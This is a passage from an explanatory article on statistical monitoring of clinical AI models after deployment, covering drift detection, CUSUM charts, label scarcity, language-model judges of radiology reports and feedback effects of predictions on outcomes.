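About 92% of checks would report a shift that had not happened. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to 4.9%. But the hospital also misses more real changes, because with 500 patients in each batch, the gap D now has to exceed about 0.12 instead of 0.086 to raise an alarm.

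Kore and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their test combines all the features into one result, so a single check needs no correction, but they repeated the check over many windows. Even if the data had never changed, about one check in 20 would have been significant. Repeated testing also causes false alarms when a hospital tracks error rates.

A newer method, presented in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), controls false alarms over time without specifying in advance which changes to look for. It is designed for text and images, where the possible changes are too many to list. An algorithm uses past data to form a hypothesis about what has changed, then bets that the next case will show the same change. If the data have not changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money,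 so large winnings are evidence of a shift.

At each step t the algorithm chooses a scoring function f, which should be high for cases from after the change and low for those from before. The return on the bet is the new case's score minus the average score of m calibration cases Z₁ to Zₘ collected earlier:

r_t = f(X_t) − (1/m) · Σ f(Zᵢ)

and the running total is

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λ · r_t)

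where λ limits the size of the bet. The alarm sounds when M reaches a chosen number, such as 1,000. If every return is zero, M grows by 1 per case and reaches 1,000 at the thousandth case. If every return is 0.5 and λ is 0.5, it gets there in 24. With enough calibration cases, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 cases, however the algorithm changes its guesses. That guarantee holds strictly only as m grows without limit, but in the experiments 30 calibration cases were enough.

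Zhou and colleagues tried the method at the University of California, San Francisco, on notes drafted by an AI scribe, software that writes up a consultation for the doctor to edit. The notes came from the rheumatology department and covered the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known update to the scribe. The betting methods detected the update considerably faster than methods with a fixed measure of change. The output of one version, which uses a language model to suggest in plain words what has changed, indicated that doctors had become less likely to restructure the notes or delete redundant text.

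Many of the rheumatologists thought the update had improved the notes, so the alarm had detected an improvement. Doctors' edits are more informative than inputs alone because they reflect some judgement of the scribe's work. But they are an imperfect substitute for labels, since doctors who come to trust the scribe too much will also edit less.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

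A hospital could also estimate the model's current accuracy without first testing whether the data have changed. The simplest way is to average the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. If the model is well calibrated, this average equals its accuracy. With 60 scans at 95% confidence and 40 at 70%, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

The same reasoning gives estimates of other measures, such as sensitivity. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and its predicted risks average 60% for the flagged patients and 2% for the other 900. About 60 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others should have the condition, so the estimated sensitivity is 60/78, or 77%.

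Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes these estimates too high. Developers usually correct this by dividing the log-odds of each prediction by a temperature T, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on labelled data. With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. But one temperature may not suit every answer. A model trained mostly on healthy patients tends to be too confident when it calls someone healthy and not confident enough when it diagnoses a rare disease.

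In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted a separate correction for each class and combined several confidence scores. They tested the method in 6,572 settings across six tasks, with medical and everyday images. Compared with the best existing methods, it reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in outlining structures. These reductions are relative, so if the older classification estimate was wrong by ten percentage points, the new one would still be wrong by about six.

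Importance weighting uses old labelled cases instead of the model's confidence. Each old case gets the weight P_cur(x)/P_ref(x), so types of patient that have become more common count for more. Testers use the same reweighting before authorisation, but they have to imagine the worst mix of patients, whereas the hospital knows the new mix.

An analyst can also estimate a new prevalence from the share q of patients whom the model flags:

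π = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of two clinics, the model had 90% sensitivity and specificity and flagged 116 of 1,000 patients in the second clinic. The formula estimates prevalence as (0.116 − 0.10)/0.80, or 2%, which is correct. But if prevalence had stayed at 10% and sensitivity had fallen to 26%, the model would also have flagged 116 patients, 26 with the condition and 90 without. The formula would again give 2%, and the clinic would conclude that the disease had become rare when the model was missing 74 of the 100 cases.

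Each method needs an assumption to make up for the missing labels:

| Method | What must be true of the current patients |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | The corrected probabilities still match how often the condition occurs |
| Importance weighting | P(Y \| X) is unchanged, and the old data include every type of current patient |
| Prevalence from the share flagged | P(X \| Y) is unchanged, so sensitivity and specificity are too |

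*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimators under strong assumptions about the source of the change. In a hospital, the patient mix may change in the same month that the data feed develops a fault, and an estimator designed for one of these changes can then be wrong about both.

### Why concept drift escapes all of these methods

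In pure concept drift, P(X) stays the same and P(Y | X) changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before vaccines existed and would greatly overestimate the risk afterwards. Suppose it sorts patients by how severe their scans look, and that the mix of scans stays the same:

| Per 1,000 patients | Before vaccination | After vaccination |
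|---|---|---|
| Severe scans | 200 | 200 |
| Mild scans | 800 | 800 |
| Average risk predicted by the model | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Deaths among patients with severe scans | 60 | 20 |
| Deaths among patients with mild scans | 16 | 8 |
| Actual risk | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The model now overstates the risk by a factor of 2.7. Without outcomes, a hospital can fill in only the first three rows, which are identical in both columns. No individual scan is unusual, the two batches have the same distribution, and the model's confidence is unchanged.

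No test that uses only the inputs X can detect a change that leaves P(X) the same, because the distribution of the test's result depends only on P(X). The test will raise an alarm exactly as often as it does when nothing is wrong, which is 5% of the time for a test at the 5% level. More unlabelled scans would not help, nor would the model's outputs, because a fixed model calculates them from X.

Real drift is seldom this pure. Vaccination would probably also change who came to hospital, and a test on the inputs might detect that. But the alarm would then depend on a side effect whose size might have little to do with the harm.

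### Monitoring as a set of hypothesis tests

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests whose error rates are known in advance. They cite a review in which only 9% of the FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Their proposal covers predictive models, not generative ones.

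They separate two questions. One is whether the data have changed, which the two-sample tests address. The other is whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin τ. If M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now, the hypotheses are

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

A hospital would normally test for a change in the data first and test the model's performance if it found one. It would then look for the groups of patients most affected and collect labels for them to recalibrate the model.

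The main argument for stating a test, margin and error rate is that others can check the plan. A regulator can also compare two manufacturers' plans, which FDA's draft guidance does not make possible. Dolin and colleagues consider the alternatives weaker. A model that keeps learning needs a constant supply of labels and leaves no fixed version to audit. Bayesian methods for finding when a change occurred need prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have.

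The proposal can still miss concept drift. Dolin and colleagues include a test for it, but that test requires labels because it compares inputs and outcomes together. They acknowledge that labels are scarce, and suggest using substitutes such as billing codes or labelling the most informative cases. If a hospital ran only the tests that need no labels in the first stage, it would never reach the second stage when drift left the inputs unchanged.

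Their performance test also assumes that the model still works acceptably unless the data show otherwise. Suppose sensitivity was 90% in 200 cancers before deployment and is 82% in 200 cancers now, and the margin is five points. The measured fall is eight points, but its standard error is about 3.5 points, so the test can't rule out that the true fall is within the margin. With roughly 700 cancers in each group, the same measured fall would be significantly larger than the margin. Before authorisation, by contrast, the manufacturer has to show that the device meets its goal. A regulator could require the same afterwards, but a hospital with few cases would often fail to show that a good model still worked.

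Tests for data shift can also flag changes that are statistically significant but clinically harmless. With 100,000 patients in each batch, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags any gap between the two cumulative distributions larger than about 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. If the share of patients aged 60 or under rose from 30% to 31%, the test would flag the change, though hardly any model would perform noticeably worse. A large hospital network could get such alerts at almost every check.

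One could require a shift to exceed a minimum size as well as be statistically significant. Guan and colleagues include such a minimum in their definition of a shift, which is a discrepancy above a preset threshold. But nobody knows where to set the threshold, because the size of a shift is a poor guide to harm. The glucose study by Leung and colleagues showed this, and the retinal and chest X-ray results suggest the same.

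An alarm from unlabelled data is therefore most useful as a reason to collect labels, as both Koch and colleagues and Kore and colleagues propose. Hospitals would also have to label some cases on a regular schedule, even without an alarm, to have any chance of detecting concept drift. Either way, they need many labels. If 2% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 200 scans will include about four from patients who have it, far too few to show whether sensitivity has fallen.

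## Tracking errors against confirmed outcomes

A hospital with biopsy results can count the cancers its model missed, and so detect concept drift even when the scans look the same. It then has to decide how many misses are too many. A model with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten on average when nothing is wrong, and in some months chance will raise that to three in ten. Statisticians call this common-cause variation. Special-cause variation has a specific source, such as a new scanner, and the goal of monitoring, according to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, is to raise an alarm when this kind is present.

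### False alarms and detection delay

In sequential monitoring, an analyst repeats a test as new cases come in. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes this with two quantities. The chart statistic C(t) summarizes the evidence of a decline by time t, and the control limit h(t) is the level at which the hospital acts. The alarm sounds the first time C(t) > h(t). The false alarm rate is how often the alarm sounds while the model still works as expected, and the detection delay is the time or number of cases between a real decline and the alarm. A lower limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

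Suppose a hospital tests every month whether sensitivity has fallen below 90%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Over 24 independent months, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The hospital could reduce this to 5% by using a threshold of about 0.2% each month. But it would then need about 143 cancers a month, compared with 69 at the 5% threshold, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80% in any one month. Each test also uses only that month's data, so six slightly bad months in a row might never cause an alarm.

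The choice of measure also affects the delay. For a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, Feng and colleagues consider three increasingly strict requirements. The hospital could require minimum positive and negative predictive values for all patients together, require them for each of several chosen subgroups, or require that the predicted risks not be too extreme for any type of patient. The strictest requirement can trigger the earliest alarm, but that alarm may concern only a tiny group of patients, or a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

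### Adding up errors with a CUSUM chart

A CUSUM chart can add up missed cancers just as it adds up small changes in the images, so it uses the earlier months as well. The version for yes-or-no results needs an acceptable failure rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁, as in the hospital outcome charts that *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes. If a failure is a missed cancer and the hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, p₀ is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.2. After each confirmed cancer, the total becomes

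Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ)

where

Wᵢ = ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69 if the model missed the cancer

Wᵢ = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.12 if it found the cancer

A miss is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, so it adds a lot. A detection is only slightly less likely, so it subtracts a little. Eight cancers might go like this:

| Cancer | Result | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
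| 1 | Found | −0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Found | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Found | −0.12 | 0.46 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.69 | 1.15 |
| 6 | Found | −0.12 | 1.03 |
| 7 | Missed | +0.69 | 1.73 |
| 8 | Missed | +0.69 | 2.42 |

The total has not yet reached the alarm limit of 3.5, but two more misses in a row would raise it to 3.81 and set off the alarm. The total never goes below zero, so that a good period cannot hide a later decline. Without this floor, 50 detections in a row would bring the total to −5.9, and the model would have to miss nine cancers in a row to bring it back above zero.

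At 90% sensitivity the score averages −0.037 per cancer, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 80% it averages +0.044, so the total climbs. The approximate consequences of three different limits are:

| Limit | Average number of cancers before a false alarm | Average number before the alarm after a fall to 80% | Delay with 200 cancers a year | Delay with 20 cancers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
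| 2.5 | 300 | 40 | 2 months | 2 years |
| 3.5 | 1,000 | 60 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 4.5 | 3,000 | 85 | 5 months | 4 years |

Raising the limit by one roughly triples the time between false alarms and delays detection by only 20 to 25 more cancers, which is a good trade-off for a large hospital. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. With a limit of 3.5, a fall to 85% would go unnoticed for about 150 cancers on average.

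*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on checking whether clinical risk models are fair to different subgroups, shows a similar trade-off in 48 runs with an artificial shift. Raising the limit from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the chart detected the shift in 38 runs instead of 41, and the average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. These averages leave out the runs in which the chart never detected the shift, so they understate how much the higher limit delays detection.

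A run of difficult patients can also trigger a false alarm on a plain CUSUM chart, even if the model's performance hasn't declined. Risk adjustment corrects for this by giving each case its own expected miss rate pᵢ. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling in the odds of a miss, each miss adds ln 2 − ln(1 + pᵢ) and each detection subtracts ln(1 + pᵢ). Missing an obvious tumour with an expected miss rate of 5% adds 0.64, while missing a faint one with an expected miss rate of 40% adds 0.36. The expected rates usually come from a regression on past cases, and if that regression is wrong, the chart will be too.

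In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) used a CUSUM chart to monitor the sensitivity of a mammography model. They fed the model simulated batches of images and, halfway through, changed the share of patients from one subgroup. They report that the chart quickly detected the resulting declines. However, every image in the simulation already had a label, and getting labels is the hardest part for hospitals.

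### How many confirmed cases a hospital needs

A hospital that does not want a continuous chart could run one test, perhaps a year after installing the model. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is

n = [(z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real. For the same fall from 90% to 80%,

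n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

If 1% of the people examined have the disease, 69 patients correspond to about 6,900 examinations. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 250 patients, or 25,000 examinations.

A hospital with 20,000 examinations a year would collect 69 cancers in about four months. One with 2,000 would need three and a half years, by which time the manufacturer may well have replaced the model. To collect 69 cancers in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients, the large hospital would need three and a half years and the small one 35 years. Choosing a different chart would not solve this problem, because too few patients in the subgroup have cancer.

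The practical remedy is to pool results. If 50 small hospitals each see two cancers a year in that subgroup, together they will reach 69 in about eight months. With federated evaluation, each hospital can send only its counts of confirmed cancers and of those the model missed, but all the hospitals must use the same model version, threshold and definition of a confirmed cancer. The coordinator also needs separate totals to catch local declines. For upgrades like those that disrupted Mia in Scotland, totals by scanner software might be more useful than totals by hospital.

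Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested such a system with two commercial chest X-ray products at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which are groups of hospitals. The software analysed past X-rays inside each trust and sent only summaries to a central dashboard. It used CUSUM charts, risk-adjusted for age and sex, to look for a doubling or halving in the odds that a product would report a given finding. Because the limits of such charts have no simple formula, the researchers simulated 5,000 stable histories for each finding and set the limit so that about 5% of them would cause a false alarm.

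The charts showed few changes, but they tracked how often the products reported a finding, not how often the products were right. Like other methods without labels, the system can therefore miss concept drift. The study shows that the federated set-up can work technically, though some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform. The platform deleted its raw records after 30 days, before anyone had extracted those from the second trust, so the results on inputs and outputs cover only the first trust.

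### Labels that arrive late or only for some patients

All these calculations assume that the hospital eventually learns who had cancer. It usually learns sooner about the cancers that the model flagged. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the model flags 80 of them. Doctors biopsy those 80 within weeks. They find the other 20 cancers only when symptoms appear or at the next screening, perhaps five of them within six months. If the hospital calculated sensitivity at six months, it would get 80/85, or 94%, although the true figure is 80%.

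To avoid this, the hospital has to follow every patient for the same length of time, say 12 months, before adding the result to the chart, which delays detection by another 12 months.

Longer follow-up does not help if nobody tests the patients whom the model classified as healthy. Statisticians call this verification bias. Feng and colleagues note that it is an old difficulty in assessing diagnostic tests, because doctors may use the test result to decide who gets a biopsy. When a model predicts a future event, treatment can also prevent that event, which requires a further correction.

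One remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged patients. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, since the usual checks on radiologists' work would no longer be available. The sample has to be large. In 10,000 examinations with 100 cancers, a model might flag 80 of the cancers and leave 8,930 scans unflagged. If radiologists reread a random tenth of the unflagged scans, or 893, they would expect to find only two of the 20 missed cancers. Each of the two represents ten missed cancers, so the estimated sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20), or 80%, which matches the true value.

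That is only the average result. About one sample in eight would contain no missed cancers, giving an estimate of 100%, and about as many would contain four or more, giving an estimate of 67% or lower. The method also assumes that the radiologists recognise every missed cancer when they look again.

Radiologists often disagree, so a label can depend on which radiologist supplied it. Kundu and colleagues labeled mammograms using radiologists' suspicion scores rather than biopsy results. They counted a mammogram as positive if its score was 4, 5 or 6, and 85% of their positives had a score of 4, which means suspicious but not confirmed. Their model's sensitivity of 68% therefore mostly measures agreement with radiologists. A chart based on such labels could raise an alarm because the hospital hired a more cautious radiologist.

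Asking doctors whether they agree with the AI is easier but can mislead even more. In the FAMOS study, readers accepted or rejected the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. A hospital that measured performance by agreement would have recorded the rise as an improvement, but the products did not change in that time, so they can't have become more accurate. Luis and colleagues suspect that the readers had started to trust the AI too readily.

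*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, a well-resourced hospital system that has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into use since 2019. The clinic's team mainly tracks each algorithm's number of runs, technical failures and user complaints. For two algorithms, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, scans no longer reached the algorithm because the description of a type of MRI scan had changed. A CUSUM chart of accuracy would have missed this problem because no new cases were coming in.

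The team also gets some labels with little extra work. For three algorithms that outline body structures, specialists correct the outlines before use, and the team saves the corrected versions to compare with the originals. These labels may make the algorithms look somewhat better than they are, since a specialist who starts from the AI's outline might leave small errors uncorrected.

### Language models as judges

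Most scans already come with a radiologist's report, so a language model could extract a label from it. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) explores this for a tool that picks out urgent cases, because radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work, and reviewing the cases by hand later takes too much expert time. *Who labels best?* adds that the results of manual review and older rule-based programs vary between readers, hospitals and styles of report.

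Automatic labels also contain errors. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* cites error rates of up to 10% in earlier work. In the example of the two clinics, a labelling error of 5% made a sensitivity of 90% look like 64%. Errors that stay constant distort a chart less, because they affect the figures before and after a decline alike, but a new version of the labelling program could cause a false alarm by changing the error rate. The label is also not independent if the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report.

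When AI writes the report itself, evaluators must judge the whole text. Pennic reported in September 2026 that the FDA had contracted Cognita Imaging for a "jury" of language models, under an 18-month contract that took effect on 22 June. The jury will score reports by people and AI, and the results should show how performance varies between patient groups, care settings and makes of scanner. Human reader studies usually cover only a few hundred cases, too few for rare conditions. Cognita plans to build on GREEN, its researchers' earlier method, in which a language model compares a report with a radiologist's and lists the clinically important differences.

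*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared GREEN and other methods with experts' ratings of 444 reports covering several types of scan. The best single judge used a method the researchers had developed and reached a Kendall's τ of 0.46. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered about 73% of pairs of reports as the experts did, compared with 50% for guessing. GREEN reached 0.45 with the same language model, but its τ fell to 0.20 when the researchers had that model reason at length before answering. Combining several models improved agreement by up to 10%, which gives some support to the idea of a jury.

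The judges also tended to miscount some errors, including omissions, and an omitted finding may be a missed tumour. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out that the order and length of the texts being compared can also bias language-model judges, and that a report with more findings offers more chances to count an error. An update that made a device's reports longer could therefore change its score without changing its accuracy.

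Human judges are not perfect either. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models agreed with expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. That comparison concerned diagnoses, not radiology reports, and the second panel scored only 30 cases.

A jury could probably already help find reports that deserve a closer look, but it is harder to justify as the only source of labels for a safety alarm. Cognita plans to send cases to radiologists when the jury finds a serious discrepancy or its members disagree. If all the models overlook the same omission, nobody will check that report, which is verification bias again. Radiologists could estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the remaining reports. GREEN compares each report with a radiologist's, so it cannot count a tumour missing from both.

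### Finding the cause of a decline

Once a hospital has confirmed a decline, it needs to know whether its patients changed or the same inputs now imply a different outcome. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss for patients with inputs x before the decline, and Z₁(x) the same average now. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and the new patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this decomposition:

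E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The part in brackets applies the old error rates to the new patients, so it measures the effect of the changed mix (covariate shift). The rest keeps the new patients and changes the error rates, which measures the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcome (concept drift). For example:

| | Share of patients before | Share now | Error rate before | Error rate now |
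|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 80% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Complex cases | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| All patients | | | 8% | 15% |

The new mix with the old error rates would give 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%. Of the seven-point rise, three points come from the changed mix and four from the changed relation. But the split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the error rates first gives two points for the relation and five for the mix. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) averages over both orders, following the way game theory divides a joint profit between partners. The method assumes that the analyst knows which variables cause which, and with the wrong causal diagram it can attribute some of the effect to parts that did not change.

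The old error rate is also unknown for any type of patient missing from the old data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares error rates only among types of patient common in both periods, and measures the effect of new or rare types separately. The remedy depends on the cause. If familiar but difficult patients have become more common, the developer can retrain the model on the old data with more weight on those patients. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the old data may be of little use, and the developer may need new labels or additional inputs. If new types of patient have appeared, the developer needs data on them.

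Singh and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts unplanned readmission. They trained it at an academic hospital and tested it at a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients. They then used the method to test which inputs could explain such declines. The top candidate for both parts of the decomposition was the number of earlier emergency department visits. This made them suspect that the variable had a different meaning at each hospital, and when they checked, they found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted in different ways.

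After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer showed a significant decline due to a changed mix in any subgroup. A small decline could remain undetected, so the correction may not have closed the whole gap. But the correction probably kept the hospital from retraining a model to fit a data error.

In other cases the patients themselves differ. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, studied a readmission model whose accuracy was 70% for general patients and 53% for those with heart failure. The gap was mainly due to covariate shift. Nearly every input differed between the groups, so comparing averages did not isolate a cause. The decomposition pointed to two diagnoses related to drug use and mental health. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients had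 used drugs or other substances at some time. Both methods need labels from before and after the change, so a hospital without the labels to detect a decline can't use either method to explain it.

### What a monitoring plan would have to specify

A monitoring plan can provide evidence of continued reliability only if a decline would probably have caused an alarm. At the hospital with 20 cancers a year and a limit of 3.5, two years without an alarm would provide almost no evidence that the model still works. The chart would have covered only 40 cancers, and it needs 60 on average to detect a fall in sensitivity to 80%. Even if the model found 36 of the 40, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 77% to 96%, which includes 80%.

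A regulator could judge this in advance if the plan specified the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure and labels | Sensitivity at the installed threshold, counting cancers that a biopsy confirms within 12 months of the scan |
| Smallest decline that matters | From 90% to 80% |
| False alarm rate | One per 1,000 cancers on average |
| Expected delay | 60 cancers, plus 12 months for the labels |
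| Response | Investigation within two weeks, with a second reader for every scan until it ends |

At 200 cancers a year, the expected delay in this example is about 16 months. In that time the model would miss about 26 more cancers than at 90% sensitivity. A regulator might find this unacceptable and ask for pooled data or a smaller tolerable decline. To make that judgment, the regulator needs to see the numbers, most of which FDA doesn't ask for in its draft guidance.

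A hospital should set its false alarm rate for everything it monitors combined. If it monitors 20 products, each on a chart that gives one false alarm every five years, staff would investigate about four false alarms a year. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control false alarms across many simultaneous tests. Without such control, staff may start to dismiss real alarms too.

The response plan also has to name who will investigate an alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians investigate together. Their responsibilities should be assigned before an alarm occurs, so that no group assumes the work belongs to another. The plan should also state what happens if labels stop arriving, because a chart without new cases looks the same as one for a model that is working well.

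## When the AI changes the outcomes it is judged by

Doctors act on a model's predictions and so change some of the outcomes, which means a hospital can misread its labels even when they are prompt and complete. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to go into septic shock, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat 80 of the 100. Of those 80, 16 go into shock instead of 32, and so do 8 of the 20 untreated patients, 24 in all. The model's apparent PPV has fallen from 40% to 24%, although it flags the same patients as before.

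Researchers use the term performativity for the effect of a model's predictions on the outcomes by which it is later judged. It mainly concerns models that predict future events, because marking a tumour on a scan does not change whether the tumour is there.

In this example, the measured PPV would rise if doctors acted on fewer of the model's flags. If they treated only 20 of the flagged patients, 36 of those flagged would go into shock, 12 more than before, and the PPV would rise to 36%. A control chart of PPV could therefore raise an alarm when the model began to help and stop when doctors began to ignore it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) warns that the models that lead to the most successful treatments may look the least accurate, and that doctors may then abandon them. The hospital would also see a PPV of 24% if nobody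 had been treated and the model really had got worse.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a harmful model can look accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, and assuming that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, the result might be:

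| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| The model decides who gets it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Because of the model, 20 patients have lost their chance of living six months, yet its AUC has gone up because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

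Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on whom doctors treat now and whom they treated before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
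| Patients likely to do well | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved this only for a model with a single yes-or-no input and an unchanged mix of patients. Real hospitals usually treated some patients before the model arrived, so the table is a warning against reading the AUC naively more than a tool for reading it correctly.

They also proved, in the same setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after installation is useless for deciding treatment. If the predictions match the outcomes in both periods, the outcomes have not changed, so either doctors treated the same patients as before or the treatment made no difference to those whose care changed. A regulator who required stable calibration for such a model would in effect be requiring that it not change patients' outcomes.

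In both examples, calibration would at least have shifted in line with the benefit or harm to patients. Fewer flagged patients went into shock than the model predicted, and fewer patients with fast-growing tumours survived than it predicted. But ordinary drift in patients or care can cause the same shifts, so the hospital still has to work out what the model contributed.

### What would have happened without treatment

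To separate the model's accuracy from the effect of treatment, statisticians give each patient two potential outcomes. Y(0) is what would happen without the treatment and Y(1) is what would happen with it. A is 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 if not, and the hospital sees only one of the two outcomes. The apparent and the causal PPV are

apparent PPV = P(Y = 1 | flagged)

causal PPV = P(Y(0) = 1 | flagged)

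In the septic shock example, the first is 24% and the second is 40%. The hospital can't find the second by looking only at untreated patients, because doctors tend to treat the sickest first. Suppose that 50 of the flagged patients have an untreated risk of 60% and the other 50 have a risk of 20%. Doctors treat 45 of the higher-risk patients and 35 of the lower-risk patients. Of the 20 left untreated, three from each group go into shock, a rate of 30%, not 40%.

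Inverse probability weighting corrects this by letting each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who got treatment:

causal PPV ≈ (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ / P(Aᵢ = 0 | Xᵢ)], summed over the untreated among n flagged patients

In the sicker group, one patient in ten went untreated, so each of the three events counts as ten. In the other group, each counts as 50/15, or 3.3. The total is 40 events in 100 patients, the correct 40%.

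The calculation rests on three assumptions. Consistency means that the outcome the hospital sees is the potential outcome under the treatment the patient received. It fails if "treatment" covers very different things, such as fluids within minutes for one patient and an antibiotic the next morning for another. No unmeasured confounding, also called conditional exchangeability, means that among patients with the same recorded data, the choice of treatment is unrelated to Y(0). If doctors recognise the sicker group by an unrecorded sign, such as a grey complexion, the hospital can't calculate the weights and is left with the 30% figure.

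Positivity means that at every level of risk, some patients get the treatment and some do not. If doctors had treated all 50 of the sicker patients, no weight could recover what those patients' risk would have been without treatment. This assumption is the hardest to meet, because doctors who trust a good model will nearly always follow it.

In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out that hospitals often give extra help after discharge to every patient above a fixed risk score, which leaves no comparable untreated patients. In a randomised trial of this help, the control group shows how well a model predicts outcomes when patients don't get the extra help, but using only that group wastes the rest of the trial's data.

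Averaging the AUCs of the treated and control groups penalises a model that gives its highest scores to the patients whom the treatment helps most, so it can lead a hospital to choose the worse of two models. Chen and colleagues instead estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment. A patient with an estimated 30% risk counts as 0.3 of a case and 0.7 of a non-case. They average this with a second estimate, which starts from the treated patients' real outcomes and subtracts the treatment's effect. In tests on simulated and real data, the method picked the better model more reliably than using the control group alone. But it needs sound estimates of risk or treatment effect, which a small trial may not supply.

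### Six ways to monitor one readmission model

To monitor causal performance continuously, a hospital has to choose what to require of the model and which data to use. Feng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the FDA, compared six combinations of these choices in their readmission study, presented in 2023 and published in 2024. The model predicts a patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment after five days, and the doctor then decides whether to book one.

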